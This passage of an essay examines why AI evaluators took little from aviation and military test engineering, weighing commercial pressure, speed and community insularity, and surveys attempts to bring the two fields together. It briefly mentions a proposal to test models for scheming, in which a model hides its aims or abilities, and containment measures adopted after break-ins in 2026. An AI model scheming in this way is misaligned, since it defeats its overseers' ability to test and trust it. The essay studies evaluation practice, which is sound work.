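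Medicine doesn't fit that view well. Doctors prescribe drugs for purposes their makers never tested, and regulators respond by collecting reports after the drug is on sale. Weidinger and colleagues describe how such reports linked COVID-19 vaccines to an inflammation of the heart muscle, which led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Open-ended use changed the kind of testing done in medicine but did not prevent it. The Pentagon's Project Maven also showed that having a buyer does not guarantee that a system will have requirements.

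The law also required drug companies to test their products, but AI companies faced no such law. Weidinger and colleagues trace the strength of American drug testing to a 1938 act, and that of car testing to an act Congress passed in 1966 after decades of rising road deaths. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* similarly reports that strict testing before release, as in aviation and nuclear energy, often followed well-documented failures. If industries come to test thoroughly in this way, AI companies had little reason to study test engineering before 2026, because they had not had a failure like that of the Sergeant York.

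Money is a related explanation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks and concluded that commercial and competitive pressures often put top scores ahead of wider concerns. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. A company can advertise a high score more easily than a table of open hazards. Because the review covered only critiques, it can't show how often benchmarks served buyers well.

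Profit is a better explanation for why companies liked benchmarks than for why the two communities stayed separate. Aircraft makers also want profits, and academic researchers relied on benchmarks for decades though they had nothing to sell.

### No time

The best direct testimony is about speed. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers showed them two methods from safety engineering: STPA, the control-based hazard analysis, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. The team then multiplies the three scores and gives priority to the failures with the highest results.

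The interviews suggested that both methods could usefully structure the companies' risk work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast-paced culture. Rismani and colleagues also describe eight earlier interviews in which Martelaro and colleagues identified the pace of development, a lack of incentives for teams, and a habit of underestimating the effort involved as obstacles.

These people were giving first impressions of methods they had just been shown, and they worked on social harms, not on whether a model could break into a network. But they were describing their own workplaces, so their answers do show an obstacle to adopting the older methods. They don't explain why people never looked at those methods in the first place.

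Michael O'Connor, a Space Force officer and former flight-test engineer, writes in *The Right Stuff for AI* that software companies tolerate more risk than aircraft developers because a flawed program is much faster to fix than a flawed aircraft, and because software failures had so far rarely killed anyone. O'Connor expected this difference in risk tolerance to shrink as AI moved into vehicles.

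The pressure to move quickly helps explain why the gap lasted once language models became products, but it can't explain how the gap began. DARPA's speech researchers had no product to rush out in the late 1980s, yet their methods already differed from the Army's. A fast-moving field can still have serious testing. Microsoft found that cybersecurity and bank regulation, where conditions keep changing, use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement.

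### Who joined the field, and what they read

Many evaluators of dangerous capabilities came from a community with its own forums, funders and worries. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how that community forms and keeps its shared beliefs. The community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The paper covers four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the career advice and read new research on the forums without meeting anyone who has tested an aircraft.

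Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives examples from the evaluators themselves. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it hired people from funding and recruiting organizations with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, the best-known funder in this circle, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine was criticizing its own patron's network.)

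AI safety researchers seldom had to explain their work to people outside their circle. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. The reasons included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to and not knowing how to write that kind of paper. Researchers who avoided the conferences nearest to their own field for these reasons were unlikely to send work to a test-engineering journal.

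The social ties are well documented, but their effect on test methods is an inference. They also can't explain why the benchmarkers, the largest group in Burden and colleagues' survey, took little from TEVV, because the benchmarking tradition is about two decades older than effective altruism. Worrying about catastrophe didn't stop people from looking at other industries, either. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and urged companies trying to build human-level AI not to skip "the straightforward step of reviewing best practices from other industries".

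Secrecy kept some results from being shared between the two communities. Some weapons reports are classified, and a former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research before publication. But the methods were mostly public, in sources such as GAO's reviews of weapons testing, the report of the 1992 workshop and the papers on ACAS X. An evaluator would have needed a reason to look for them, and perhaps a colleague who knew where to find them.

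### Attempts at contact

From 2024 on, people on both sides made a more deliberate effort to connect the two communities. That year Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, called for a science of evaluations and cited aviation as a field that had moved from risky experiments to formal standards. Bloomfield and Rushby also wrote a paper for a 2024 conference of the UK institute, drawing on the experience of critical-systems engineers. It is hard to trace any particular change in the institute's tests to their paper.

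Apollo's own writing did begin to borrow from military testing, though only as advice. The 2024 call had used aviation just as an example to admire. In October, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) made proposals to the Pentagon in the Pentagon's own terms. It proposed that testers first look for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities, during developmental testing. Operational testing would then repeat the work in realistic settings, starting where little could go wrong, and send any worrying behavior back to the developmental stage. Agencies would write down the results they expected in the test master plan before testing began.

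Weidinger and colleagues, who proposed an evaluation science, came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. One of them, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, led the red-teaming study that Burden and colleagues use as their typical example of the evals tradition. Weidinger's group wanted evaluators to track real-world performance, keep refining their measures and build lasting institutions. They cited a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative-AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Someone would have to repeat that count to show that the proposal has had an effect.

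Microsoft began its study in December 2024 by gathering experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. It left out weapons testing and robotics, the two fields with the most experience of machines that act alone. The experts agreed that every testing system trades safety against other goals, such as efficiency and innovation, and that early design choices are hard to undo. Microsoft published the case studies and a podcast series, and named three qualities that good tests need: a precise definition of what they examine, standard methods, and results that people can interpret. These qualities are sensible, but a company could agree with all three without changing how it tests.

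Other contacts were smaller. A NASA researcher was among the discussion leaders at a National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI in February 2025. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argued that red-teaming belongs within the wider practice of TEVV, as the US government's cybersecurity agency also holds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) started from established test practice and examined which of its assumptions are harder to maintain with AI agents. These include the assumptions that testers can specify the right behavior in advance and that the system stays the same after testing.

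The broadest attempt came from NIST, which had supplied DARPA's speech tests and hosted the 1992 workshop. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers organizations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments, and explicitly covers language models and agents. An organization decides what it wants to know, then assembles a set of tests to provide that data, much as an athletics competition combines several events. NIST was still asking the public what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" should mean, with comments due October 6. Putting language models under the older field's name is itself a change, but the draft doesn't show whether anyone will test differently.

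The clearest changes in practice were the containment measures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted after the break-ins of 2026. Nobody can show that any of the proposals led to a change as definite. This is only one episode, and the measures may owe more to computer security than to weapons testing. Still, it fits the history of cars and drugs better than it fits the idea that evaluators lacked only an introduction to the older field.

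### What would settle the question

Only two of the explanations rest on reasons that people in AI gave. Researchers set formal verification aside in 2016 because it often did not work for modern machine learning, and company staff described in 2022 how the pace of work would get in the way of hazard analysis. The close social network is also documented, but nobody has shown that it determined which tests people ran. The lack of a buyer, the lack of a law, commercial pressure and confusion over words may all have contributed, but the evidence for them is circumstantial and comes mostly from timing and comparison with other industries.

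Interviews could help a lot in deciding which of these explanations matters most. Most of the people who designed the first dangerous-capability tests are still working, and a historian could ask what they had read and what they had rejected. If they knew the Pentagon's methods and found them unsuitable, the main reason would be the difference between the systems being tested. If they had never heard of those methods, separate networks and publications would be the better explanation. If they wanted to use the methods but a manager refused them the time, the main reason would be speed or money.

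People tend to remember events as more orderly as the years pass, so the historian would also want drafts, emails and meeting notes from the time. Job histories would show how many evaluators had worked for a test agency, an aircraft maker or a car company, and whether teams with such people kept better records of hazards and requirements than teams without them.

Roytburg and Miller's method could measure the gap between the two communities if somebody added robotics, reliability and defense-testing publications, along with system cards and forum posts. Counting citations alone would probably overstate the contact between them, because a passing reference to aviation in the introduction to a chatbot paper would count too. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that when papers on AI safety and AI ethics mention the other field, they rarely go beyond a superficial reference.
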